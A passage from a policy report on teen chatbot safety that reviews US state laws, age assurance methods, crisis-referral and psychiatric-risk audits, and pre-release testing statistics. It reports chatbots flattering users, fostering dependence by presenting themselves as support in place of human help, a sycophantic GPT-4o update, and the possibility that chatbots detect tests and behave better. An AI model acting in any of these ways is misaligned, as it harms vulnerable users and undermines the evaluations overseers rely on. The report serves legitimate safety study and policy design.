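This is also the closest thing to a repeat incident in OpenAI's teen protections. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the company's earlier parental controls in November 2025 and found weak age assurance and delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI introduced automatic age prediction in January 2026, but the same kinds of weakness appeared again that September. The two groups used different tests, so their results cannot show whether the delays got shorter.

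Several of these gaps can combine. For an alert to reach a parent, the company must recognize the user as a teenager, the parent and teenager must have linked their accounts, and the system must notice the danger. If the chances were 80 percent, 30 percent and 50 percent, the chance of all three would be

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12.

With these invented numbers, doubling the detection rate to 100 percent would protect only 24 percent of teenagers in danger. Persuading more parents to link their accounts might help more.

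### How far simulated teenagers stand for real ones

All of these tests used adults or software posing as children. This is partly unavoidable, because it would be unethical to ask a suicidal teenager to test whether a chatbot makes things worse. The limitation matters more for some questions than for others.

The artificiality of a test matters least when testers are checking whether a feature works at all. If a tester explicitly asks for help planning suicide and the alert system sends no alert, it makes little difference that the tester was not a real user. A script also doesn't need to be perfectly realistic to show a change over time, provided that testers use the same one before and after the fix.

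Simulations are much less useful for estimating how many children come to harm. The 26 percent rate of missed referrals comes from 201 prompts that researchers wrote, and nobody knows how closely their mix of subjects matches what teenagers type. Teenagers would see fewer hotline referrals than that rate suggests if their conversations were mostly about depression, where referrals almost disappeared, and more if they talked more about substance use.

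Testers may also behave differently from the people they imitate. The Center's researchers kept pushing after a refusal, which many teenagers would not do, so their results may overstate the danger. But the personas in the alert test disclosed everything plainly and early, while a real teenager might only hint at a problem or take it back as a joke. When one tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

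Age prediction is especially hard to test with simulated users. OpenAI uses signals such as an account's age and the times of day it is used. Testers tried to copy these by chatting both during and after school hours, but a week-old account with many deliberate mentions of locker combinations may not look like a real 13-year-old's. The system could therefore be better at detecting real children than at detecting people posing as them.

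The same reply may also affect a child and a tester very differently. PBS reported that earlier research by Common Sense Media found 13- and 14-year-olds significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. A transcript can show that ChatGPT said something dangerous, but not whether a child would have believed it or acted on it.

OpenAI has the real conversations and could answer many of these questions. It could have independent clinicians read a random sample of conversations from teen accounts, with names removed, and judge which ones needed a hotline or an alert. Comparing their judgments with what ChatGPT did would give the rate both sides dispute, and repeating this after each major update would show whether a fix had lasted. The institute has asked OpenAI to share data for independent evaluation. Teenagers' privacy is a good reason to restrict who sees such a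 sample, but OpenAI could still publish the totals.

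## Rules on what a chatbot may say and do

A provider that could be sued over a chatbot's bad reply needs a written standard in advance. US legislators have been writing such standards quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September. Most have similar aims, but small differences in wording can determine whether a harmful reply breaks the law.

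### Four ways to write a rule

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has stopped eating lunch, and it replies that she need not tell her mother because it understands her better. Whether the provider has broken the law depends on how legislators wrote it:

| Type of rule | Example | Does the reply break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | The notice in California's SB 243 that a chatbot is artificial | No, if the notice appeared |
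| Duty to take reasonable measures | Most state protections for minors | Only if the provider's precautions were inadequate |
| Ban on listed features | New York's S9051B | Probably, however careful the provider was |
| Ban on products capable of harm | California's AB 1064, which the governor vetoed | The provider may have broken it before she typed anything |

A prosecutor can use a screenshot to prove that a required notice was missing. Proving that precautions were inadequate requires the company's records of what it tested, what it knew and what a fix would have cost. Proving that a chatbot has a banned feature requires little more than a transcript. Under a ban on capabilities, the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was harmed, because offering a product with those capabilities is itself the offense.

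Stricter rules are harder for a provider to be sure of obeying. A ban on capabilities is the extreme case, because no amount of testing can prove that a chatbot will never give a harmful reply.

### What the state laws require

*Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes twelve state laws as "more alike than they are different." All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Ten add protections for minors, usually including measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Colorado also restricts chatbots from posing as lawyers, dietitians or health care providers. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The count does not include S9051B or Adam's Law, which came later.

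Under SB 243, a provider must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but it must always tell users it knows are minors. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Written erotic roleplay with a 14-year-old might involve neither, so a provider could allow it without clearly breaking this part of the law. Adam's Law, which Senator Steve Padilla's office describes as building on SB 243, also covers romantic roleplay.

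### How Connecticut changed its mind

Connecticut's reputation for the strictest wording of the twelve rests on a draft. *Unpacking SB5* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warned in May 2026 that the state's new law might work as a ban on chatbots for anyone under 18. Tobey and colleagues repeated the firm's description of the law in September. That description matches a committee draft from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), which prohibited offering a minor an AI companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the product was "capable of" encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction or several other kinds of conduct.

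The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), as signed by Governor Ned Lamont, contains no such ban. A provider may offer the product to minors if its measures to prevent the listed conduct "meet or exceed industry standards." The legislature also dropped a requirement that chatbots offering minors mental health services have strong clinical trial evidence, and it left enforcement to the attorney general instead of letting families sue under these provisions. If Tobey and colleagues are right about the other eleven states, none of the twelve laws bans a product for what it is capable of.

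Industry objections to a California bill help explain why legislators retreat from this wording. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records a warning from a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that a provider could be liable for encouraging an eating disorder if its chatbot gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager who had not mentioned having one. The bill also barred chatbots from putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, and the coalition raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa. An exception could solve the Santa problem, but the weight-loss case is harder because the same reply can help one teenager and endanger another, and the chatbot may have no way to tell them apart.

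Connecticut's replacement has the opposite weakness. If most companies take poor precautions, a provider might meet "industry standards" by being no worse than its competitors. Courts have long refused to judge negligence this way. In 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. A Connecticut court could avoid the problem by reading "standards" to mean standards published by an expert body, if it could find any.

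Other terms in the Act are vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the Act does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence," which providers must prevent, or the "evidence-based methods" they must use to detect a crisis. Vague terms let the law adapt as research improves, but until a court or the attorney general interprets them, even careless providers can believe they are complying.

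### New York's twelve unsafe features

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known as S9051B, covers generative chatbots that give "ongoing, adaptive responses," so it appears to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. A research or technical tool is exempt only if it cannot discuss other subjects.

Four of the twelve features are dangerous: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; producing sexually explicit content; and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails. Several others concern how human the chatbot seems. It may not suggest that it is alive or has emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user or mislead minors about being a machine. It also may not ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions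 or use personal information from an earlier session. Under the last category, the attorney general may add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

As LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores called the bill "the strongest law in the country" for protecting children from predatory AI. The law may also restrict some harmless uses. A history teacher could not have pupils interview a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln, because the chatbot would be presenting itself as human. A chatbot asked to choose between two openings for an essay could probably say that one is clearer, but perhaps not that it likes that one better. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York business group, objected that an earlier version would cover educational tools and effectively keep minors from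 using them.

Judging by the essay example, this overstates the problem, because a provider can often comply by changing how the chatbot phrases a useful answer. The loss of the Lincoln exercise is real, but small if the ban protects children who would otherwise believe that a character loves them.

The statute applies if a feature produces the prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. On a strict reading, one flattering sentence in a million replies would violate it. But the law prohibits "design features," and a provider could argue that a rare error is not a feature of its design. The attorney general can settle some of these questions by regulation. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no such rules by the end of October, two months before the law takes effect. Courts would also have to resolve the free-speech objection to provisions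 such as the one on flattery.

### Rules abroad and OpenAI's own rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025. The ban resembles New York's list but applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would rarely cover ordinary flattery. The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, under similar conditions, and has a disclosure requirement similar to California's.

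Australia relies on industry codes that its online safety regulator registered in 2025. Since March 2026, these codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, placed most of its duties on search engines and services where users share content, which left a gap for chatbots that talk to one person at a time.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to keep minors from becoming overly dependent on it or addicted to it. They also require content to reflect "core socialist values," so a government can use content standards to protect itself as well as users. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly talks of suicide. No US state law goes that far, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users would need a very large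 staff to do it.

Companies also write content standards. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and in December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support offline. Such a document can include reasons and examples, so it may guide a model in situations legislators did not anticipate.

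But OpenAI can rewrite the document at will, like its other policies, and did so in October 2026. The model also may not follow a written principle, as the Youth AI Safety Institute found when it tested whether ChatGPT encouraged emotional dependence. A statute could make such a document more useful by requiring the provider to follow the published version and announce any change in advance.

### The crisis-referral rule

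Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In September, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user refuses the referral. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements written by clinicians, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act.

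When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then sent ten messages about medieval history.

The 17 chatbots gave a referral in the first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. On this evidence, all 17 would do well under a rule that requires only a referral.

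The 17 chatbots differed widely in how they responded when users refused outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half their conversations. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave crisis line numbers, and when the user declined, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," though it also asked about the user's safety in the same reply. In general, the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support.

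The audit included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the newer version persisted less. Average persistence fell most in OpenAI's two pairs, by about half. In both Claude pairs, persistence stayed close to zero, so it had little room to fall.

A chatbot can sustain its refusals and still give the user poor care. Gemini 3.7 Flash sustained slightly more refusals than GPT-5.6 Luna, but it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies after the change of subject, compared with 90.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all the chatbots, only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help also asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

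The scoring may also unfairly penalize thoughtful replies. Nepal and colleagues stopped the refusal phase at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that answered a refusal by asking "What worries you about calling?" and would have suggested an alternative in its next message would score zero. The 2 percent figure does not show how often this happened, because it covers only replies that urged outside help.

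The researchers also accessed the models through software, without the hidden instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. The simulated user never softened or explained a refusal. The results are therefore better evidence of how differently the models behave than of what a particular ChatGPT or Gemini user would see.

Even so, the audit exposes a gap in the stricter state laws. According to Tobey and colleagues, Oregon requires "additional intervention" for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Connecticut's Act requires another referral, consistent with clinical best practices, if the user expresses a risk again. But someone who says "I'd rather keep talking to you" has not clearly expressed a new risk. A chatbot could then drop the subject and arguably comply with both laws, though the user is in as much danger as before.

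California's reporting rule could reward providers for repeating crisis referrals, even when fewer people seek help as a result. Providers must report each year how many referrals they issued, but not what happened next. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 people in crisis. One repeats a hotline number ten times to each person, and 100 of them call. The other gives the number once and asks what is keeping the person from calling, and 200 call. If every repetition counts, the first provider would report 10,000 referrals and the second 1,000, which would make the less effective chatbot look more diligent.

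### Drafting a better rule

A better rule would cover what happens after the first referral. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage someone at risk to accept help and put them in touch with it. A statute based on that idea might read:

When a user's messages indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, the provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that its chatbot:

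1. refers the user to a specific source of human help;
2. if the user declines, asks what makes that help hard to accept and suggests an alternative that fits the answer;
3. does not present itself as a replacement for human help;
4. asks about the user's safety again later in the conversation, even if the subject has changed; and
5. does not end the conversation merely because the user declined help.

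Because the rule requires "reasonable measures," a provider would not violate it over a single missed question, but could if its chatbot routinely gave up after one refusal.

This draft handles some difficult cases well. A teenager with an abusive father may refuse to tell a parent, and the chatbot could suggest a school counselor or a text line instead. An adult may refuse to call a hotline because the last call brought the police. Repeating the hotline number ten times might lead that person to switch to a chatbot with no safeguards. The draft requires only one question, one alternative and a later check.

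The rule handles emergencies badly because a conversation about the drawbacks of hotlines could waste time when a user has a plan and the means to carry it out. It needs an exception telling the chatbot to urge immediate emergency help first and to keep doing so. In the audit, chatbots adjusted only modestly when a user disclosed intent, sustaining an average of 1.26 more refusals than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They were much more likely to return to the referral after the subject changed.

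Users also exaggerate. Someone who writes "this homework makes me want to die" probably does not need a hotline, and people who constantly see the hotline number may learn to ignore it. Connecticut's protocol applies only when a user's words "clearly" indicate a risk, which would exclude most jokes but also some real hints. It would be better to let the chatbot ask a short question when the meaning is unclear and apply the full protocol if the answer is worrying.

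In New York, the draft could conflict with S9051B. If a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks about medieval history, a chatbot that interrupts to ask how she is feeling may be asking an unsolicited question about her emotions. If she returns the next day, S9051B would also restrict its use of what she said about her mental health. These provisions protect children from chatbots that exploit their feelings, but they could also prevent a chatbot from using earlier evidence that a child is in danger. The legislature could fix this with an exception for checking on a user's safety.

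A provider could still follow the draft mechanically, such as by attaching the same question to every referral and ignoring the answer. Careful wording cannot prevent this, so someone has to test whole conversations and judge whether the suggested alternatives make sense. The steps are also unproven so far. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which kind of continued conversation best helps people seek care, and programs that encourage help-seeking have generally improved attitudes more than behavior. A legislature would do well to put the duty in the statute and let a regulator revise the steps as evidence arrives.

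### Age assurance

The crisis rule can protect users of any age, because most adults lose little when a chatbot asks whether they are safe. A single rule for all ages suits romantic roleplay less well, because many adults want it but few people would allow it for a 12-year-old. Rules that treat minors differently only work if companies can tell which users are minors.

The laws differ in what a provider must know about a user's age before special protections for minors apply. SB 243's protections apply to users the provider "knows" are minors, which gives the provider a reason not to find out. Connecticut's also apply when the provider "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. But the Act excuses a provider that had reason to believe, before offering the chatbot, that the user was an adult. A provider could have reason to believe both about the same user. For example, the institute's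 testers registered as 19-year-olds and later told ChatGPT they were 13, and it is unclear whether the original registration would excuse the provider.

Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, while Georgia limits that duty according to the risk that a user could reach sexually explicit features. New York goes further by barring providers from offering the twelve unsafe features to anyone unless they have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a known minor. Providers must therefore check adults' ages or give them the restricted version too.

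Providers can choose among several methods, none of which is both accurate and private:

| Method | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date the user enters | Children can lie |
| Device or app-store signal | An age entered when someone set up the account | The entry may be false, or children may share the device |
| Age prediction | Conversations and patterns of use | It takes time and involves monitoring everyone |
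| Face estimation | A photograph or video | It is unreliable near the cutoff |
| Identity document | An official record | It can expose the user's identity, and some people have no document |

When software estimates age from a face, a higher cutoff blocks more minors but also rejects more adults. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported an average error of about three years for the best program on one set of visa photographs. If errors of that size follow a bell curve and are equally likely to be too high or too low, someone who has just turned 17 would pass as 18 or older about 40 percent of the time. Requiring an estimate of at least 25 would reduce this to about 2 percent, but it would also reject about 90 percent of 20-year-olds, who would then have to prove their age another way.

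Prediction has a similar trade-off. If *m* is the share of users who are minors, *s* the share of minors the system catches and *f* the share of adults it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged users who are adults is

(1 − m)f / [(1 − m)f + ms].

Suppose 10 percent of a million users are minors, and the system catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. The provider could catch more minors by lowering the threshold for flagging users, but more adults would then have to prove their age.

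The privacy objection is especially serious for chatbots because people tell them things they would not say under their own names. A provider that holds identity documents alongside conversations about illness, sex or suicide is an attractive target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals about users' ages. Some adults, possibly including some who badly need help, may stop asking for it if they have to identify themselves first.

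Supporters of age checks can reply that a chatbot needs to know only whether someone is an adult, not who they are. New York requires providers to offer at least two ways to check age, one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. Under California's AB 1043, passed in 2025, a device's operating system asks for an age when someone sets up an account and gives apps only a bracket, such as 13 to 15. Adam's Law requires companion chatbots to use that bracket. This reveals very little about the user, but it protects a child only if whoever set up the account entered the right age.

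New York also requires providers to delete the information collected for an age check immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. This limits what a thief could steal, but makes it harder for an investigator to find out later why a provider treated a 13-year-old as an adult. A provider could record the method and result without keeping the user's face image or document, if the attorney general's rules allow it. Investigators could check the method by testing it on volunteers whose ages they already know.

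## Testing before release and independent audits

A duty to take "reasonable measures" protects users only if someone checks that the measures work, ideally before teenagers use the chatbot. Testers mostly do this by holding simulated conversations with a chatbot and scoring its replies. It is hard to run enough of these conversations, score them fairly and decide how many failures are too many.

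### A test from start to finish

Testers begin by defining the harm, because "unsafe" is too vague to score. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides psychiatric risk into 13 dimensions, such as validating distorted beliefs, helping to plan risky actions and inviting the user to depend on the chatbot, and scores each from 1 to 10.

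Next they created 30 profiles for simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment) with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They told the simulated users not to ask outright for methods of self-harm or violence, so a chatbot could not do well just by refusing obvious requests.

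A language model then played each user three times against each of nine chatbot models:

5 × 6 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations.

Each conversation ran for up to ten turns (one message and one reply each), ending early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. That model also had instructions to provoke failures, so the results show how chatbots behave under pressure and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users come to harm.

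Clinicians could not read all 6,329 turns every time a company updated its product, so another language model scored them. To check the model's scores, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings of how concerning a reply was had a correlation of 0.49 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same reply was only 0.41, so the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. That much disagreement among experts about single replies limits how precise any pass mark can be.

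Chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and their replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior, 1.02 out of 10. GPT-5 had the second lowest, 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

Claude models had played the users and scored the replies, which might have favored Claude. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that favoritism does not explain its lead. The result is reassuring, but a fair comparison would require retesting the other eight models with GPT-5 too. Microsoft, whose own chatbot was not among the nine, paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the audit's designers.

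The audit also found that when researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies were less concerning for at least five turns. The average improvement was only about 0.4 points, but it suggests that testing can help a provider identify when to intervene.

### Companion apps in a crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public versions of eight chatbots from six products, including three Character.AI characters. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The team wrote six personas, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, with two versions of each, one thinking about suicide and one planning it. They ran ten 20-turn conversations per version on each chatbot, for a total of 960.

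GPT-5.4 then flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
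| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

With 120 conversations per chatbot, chance could explain a difference of about 9 points between Claude and GPT-5.5, so the test does not establish that Claude was safer. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between those two and the companion apps.

Grok fully recognized the user's risk in 85 percent of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. A test that scored only whether a chatbot noticed the crisis would have missed the harmful behavior. From the thinking stage of the crisis to the planning stage, the share of conversations with five or more flags rose from 65 to 100 percent for Grok but fell from 23 to 10 percent for GPT-5.5.

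The scoring was checked less rigorously than in the psychiatric audit. Six experts said whether they agreed with the definition of each behavior, but their agreement does not show that GPT-5.4 applied the definitions as a clinician would. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care," the behavior that increased most in companion apps between the two stages. Liao and colleagues revised the definitions in response. The personas also used Singaporean English and local languages, which some chatbots may handle less well. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although modest scoring errors would not change the overall findings.

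### How many conversations a pass mark needs

Both evaluations compare products but don't determine which are safe enough to release. To decide that, someone has to choose the highest failure rate the public should tolerate, then work out how many tests would show that a chatbot stays below it.

The limit of about 3/*n* mentioned earlier comes from the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well when the failure rate is *p*. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

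(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If testers run 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in a million such conversations. To lower that limit to 10 in a million, they would need 300,000 conversations without a failure.

Repeating the same profile adds less information than these figures assume. The psychiatric audit had only 90 conversations per model, so even a perfect record would have left room for a failure rate of 3.3 percent. Repeated runs also tended to turn out alike, with a correlation of 0.75 across the audit. If testers run each profile *m* times and the runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* conversations are worth roughly

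n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the correlation was just as high within each model, the 90 conversations were worth only 36, and a perfect record would have allowed a failure rate of about 8 percent. Testers would learn more from new profiles than from further repetitions.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good chatbots. Suppose the limit is a 0.1 percent failure rate and a chatbot's true rate is half that. It would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure only 22 percent of the time. If the test instead used 30,000 conversations and allowed 20 failures, this chatbot would pass about 92 percent of the time, while one exactly at the limit would pass about 4 percent.

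Providers could also retake a test until their chatbot passes. A chatbot at the 0.1 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the smaller test by luck, so a provider that took it 14 times would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. A rule should therefore require providers to report every attempt and to repeat the test for each new version.

A pass mark also has to specify the length of a conversation. If a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of failing on each turn, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 turns is

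1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Keeping this below 0.1 percent would require a failure rate of about one in 50,000 turns. Real turns are not independent. Replies in the psychiatric audit got worse over time, so a short test could understate the danger of a long conversation. But if most failures occur in the same few conversations, fewer users will encounter a failure than the formula predicts.

Some failures need a stricter limit than others. Even Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one flag in 47 percent of its conversations in the Singapore evaluation, so requiring no flags would probably fail every chatbot on the market. But if fewer than five flags were enough to pass, a chatbot could pass after giving a user a suicide method. A regulator could instead set a very low limit for supplying suicide methods and a higher one for clumsy reassurance.

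### The update that passed its tests

Even a very large test misses faults that nobody thought to look for. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much too agreeable. It flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day.

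OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results.

The trial with users may have made the fault harder to see. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies, and then relied on users again to judge it. The *Science* study of sycophancy found that people tend to trust a flattering chatbot more. OpenAI had also combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, but it thinks they may have caused the problem together.

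OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behavior even when its other measurements looked good. Both changes are sensible, but the second depends on managers holding back an update that users like when a few testers are uneasy about it, and managers had just declined to do that.

### Testing the app that people use

The psychiatric audit tested its models through programming interfaces, which make it practical to run hundreds of conversations. The models ran without the hidden instructions, filters and memory that an app may add, so the results may not hold for the app.

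*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot behavior in the ChatGPT app and through the programming interface (API). In 56 conversations of 20 turns, split evenly between the two, a simulated user discussed conspiracy theories, apparent delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o's harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method. But if the direction of the difference can change from one model to the next, testers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

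Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with those from an August test through the same interface. Harmful behavior was about ten times as common as protective behavior in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The product's name had not changed, so a regulator still relying on the August test would have misjudged how the chatbot behaved in October.

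A larger comparison suggests that other chatbots also perform differently in their apps than through their programming interfaces. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine standard tests. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the programming interface than in the app. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions did not reliably remove the gap. Most of the tests measured general ability, so the results are only indirect evidence about how an app treats someone in distress.

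A chatbot can also respond differently to speech than to text. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told each of four chatbots about an injury from a fight, 30 times by text and 30 times by voice. In text, every chatbot advised medical care every time. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, ChatGPT 21 times and Grok only 10 times. This was a single scenario, but a test that used only text would have missed the difference.

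Outsiders can test the apps directly, but slowly. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 messages every three hours to stay within the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, 3,000 conversations of 20 turns would take 50 days. An auditor would need the provider to give faster access to the complete product, with its filters and account settings switched on.

Tests can also mislead if a chatbot recognizes them and behaves better, as the Children's Advocacy Institute warned. The psychiatric audit found no chatbot that identified the audit, and clinicians rated only 1 percent of the exchanges as clearly artificial. But a chatbot might react to signs of a test without mentioning them. A provider could check for this by comparing its test results with a sample of real conversations on the same subjects, with names removed. If the chatbot did much better in the tests,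 the provider would have reason to distrust them.

### What Adam's Law requires

When Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, he promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year, according to the California Legislature. That bill became Adam's Law, which he signed in September 2026. Padilla, who had written SB 243, wrote it with Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Wicks said they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders," according to Senator Steve Padilla's office.

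Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only US law that requires companion chatbot providers both to assess risks to children and to undergo independent child safety audits. The news organization CalMatters (2026) publishes the enacted text, which phases in the duties over five years:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect |
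| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, default settings and crisis protocols |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to open a channel for complaints |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots from large providers |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption ends for providers with revenue below $500 million |

The law also repeals SB 243's special protections for known minors, and the enacted text does not appear to delay the repeal until the replacements take effect in July 2027. If there is no delay, California will have weaker protections for children in the first half of 2027 than it had in 2026. SB 243's rule on crisis referrals for users of all ages remains.

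Providers must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the attorney general's proposed rules would not let a provider rely on the age a user declares if a browser does not supply the age signal that an app receives. A provider that excludes children avoids most of the other duties, which could lead some companies to ban teenagers instead of making their chatbots safer.

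Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the provider must assess the risks of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. It must also summarize its test results, describe its methods and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks.

The law does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of conversations, or require providers to test long conversations or the complete app. This leaves room for methods to improve, but a provider could ask a bare model a few hundred single questions and argue that it had complied. A modification counts as substantial if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. OpenAI had expected its GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle," so a provider in the same position might conclude that it did not need a new assessment.

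The provider must publish a child safety policy, but only as a "high-level description." Unless a parent changes the default settings, the chatbot may not send push notifications, remember earlier conversations or let a child chat for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. Older teenagers can still reopen saved conversations. At one turn a minute, an hour allows 60 turns, three times as many as in the Singapore evaluation. Providers that test only 20-turn conversations would miss the longer ones the law allows.

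Padilla's office described the bill as requiring notice to a parent when a child faces a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text lets the provider choose whether to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Notice is mandatory, where practicable, only once the provider knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The choice protects children with abusive parents, but because of it, a parent who has linked accounts might not hear about an emergency.

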